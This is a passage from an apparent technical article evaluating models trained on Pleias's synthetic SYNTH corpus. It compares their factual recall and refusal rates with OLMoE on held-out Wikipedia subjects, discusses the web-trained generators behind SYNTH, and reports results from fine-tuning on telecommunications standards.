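Those 600 articles come from a second test, which shows the SYNTH models' knowledge more clearly. The team started from Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which editors have reviewed for quality, and removed all vital articles and seeds. It then picked 600 subjects with about the same page views as the 500 seed subjects and the same proportion of people. It asked Baguettotron-MoE and OLMoE the same question. OLMoE was trained on web text and has about as many active parameters as Baguettotron-MoE but half as many in total.

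| Model | Subjects | Declined to answer (%) | Precision when it answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | Seed articles | 19.8 | 81.8 |
| Baguettotron-MoE | Other articles | 66.8 | 61.7 |
| Baguettotron-MoE | Other articles whose titles never appear in SYNTH | 74.2 | 55.2 |
| OLMoE | Seed articles | 0.8 | 82.7 |
| OLMoE | Other articles | 7.2 | 81.1 |
| OLMoE | Other articles whose titles never appear in SYNTH | 11.9 | 77.5 |

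Outside its seeds, Baguettotron-MoE declined to answer about two-thirds of the time, and when it did answer, 38% of the claims the judge could check were wrong. OLMoE's results hardly changed. The judge found 960 supported facts in Baguettotron-MoE's answers and 10,581 in OLMoE's. Part of this elevenfold gap comes from OLMoE's longer answers, which contain about 45 facts each compared with 18, but most of it comes from OLMoE answering more often and being right more often.

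The model's factual knowledge is thus essentially limited to the seed articles. It learned English, reasoning and how to answer questions from SYNTH, but it could not use these skills to work out the career of a person whose article Pleias had left out. OLMoE's pre-training data included web pages about many of the 600 subjects, though nobody had selected those subjects.

About half of the 600 titles appear somewhere in SYNTH, usually in passing, because Wikipedia articles mention one another's subjects. Baguettotron-MoE declined 59% of the time on these subjects and 74% of the time on those that SYNTH never names. When it did attempt one of the latter, only slightly more than half of its checkable claims were correct. The title of an article about a ship or a battle reveals some facts, and the model can guess others.

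Training on SYNTH partly succeeded in teaching models to decline to answer. Baguettotron-MoE learned this from the 20% of queries that call for something other than a confident answer, whereas Phi-4 needed a separate stage of training. The uncertainty symbols in Baguettotron-MoE's reasoning are a weaker signal of whether its facts are supported. On seed subjects, 50% of its facts were supported when the reasoning contained mostly confident symbols and 41% when it contained mostly uncertain ones. For Monad, the symbols made no difference to accuracy.

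Refusals make a narrow model safer to use, but they don't add to its knowledge. To do that, Pleias proposes adding seeds. At SYNTH's rate of about 1.4 million generated tokens per article, covering all 6.7 million Wikipedia articles would take roughly 9 trillion tokens. The estimate is rough because a typical article is much shorter than a vital one, but it is close to the 8 trillion tokens on which Meta trained WikiExpert. Even then, the seeds would leave out most of what is on the web, because Wikipedia does.

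### Web text at one remove

SYNTH replaces web text in the training of the final model, but the models used to generate it were themselves trained on web text. Pleias fine-tuned its generators from Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, using 81,264 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models had learned to write fluent English and to reason from corpora of trillions of tokens. Nobody has shown that SYNTH could be produced without using web-trained models at any stage.

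The generators may also have passed on facts of their own. Pleias criticises EntiGraph for letting its generator add claims that aren't in the source, but describes no step in its own question-and-answer pipeline that checks each answer against the passage. According to *SYNTH*, Pleias used formal checks or a language model as judge in some pipelines. The held-out test suggests that any facts the generators added were too few to give the models wide knowledge.

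Pleias presents the all-synthetic recipe more as a controlled experiment than as a replacement for the web. It concedes in the release post that such training will not yet produce a model like GPT-5, and *It's All Training* lists mixing synthetic and original text as future work. Another developer, Chenebaux (2026), has already tried this in *Nautile-370M*, training a 371-million-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of educational web pages, for factual coverage, and 250 billion tokens of SYNTH and similar text, for reasoning and following instructions.

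### A narrow source that is enough: telecommunications

A small set of seeds is less of a problem when all the questions will be about the same documents. To adapt Baguettotron-600M to telecommunications, Pleias used about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia articles on the subject and 90 million tokens of standards from 3GPP, which writes the specifications for mobile networks. From these, Pleias generated 460 million tokens, about ten texts per paragraph instead of a hundred, and fine-tuned the model on them.

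| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TeleQnA (multiple-choice questions on telecommunications) | 41.6 | 56.7 |
| Supported facts in answers about the 3GPP standards | 21.5 | 38.8 |

The team also had Claude Opus 4.5 grade answers to 50 telecommunications questions on a scale of 0 to 100. The original model scored 27.8, a version fine-tuned on text from the Wikipedia articles alone scored 58.7, and a version that also used the standards scored 67.8. Most of the improvement came from 3 million tokens of encyclopedia text, perhaps because the model learned what the field's acronyms stand for, having previously invented plausible expansions. With only 50 questions and one judge, the 9 points that the standards added could be partly noise.

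Even after the fine-tuning, the source supported fewer than two in five of the facts the model gave about the standards. Ten texts per paragraph may have been too few. The team did not test training on the raw standards or using a search system to find the relevant clause. A search system could well be more accurate for exact specifications.
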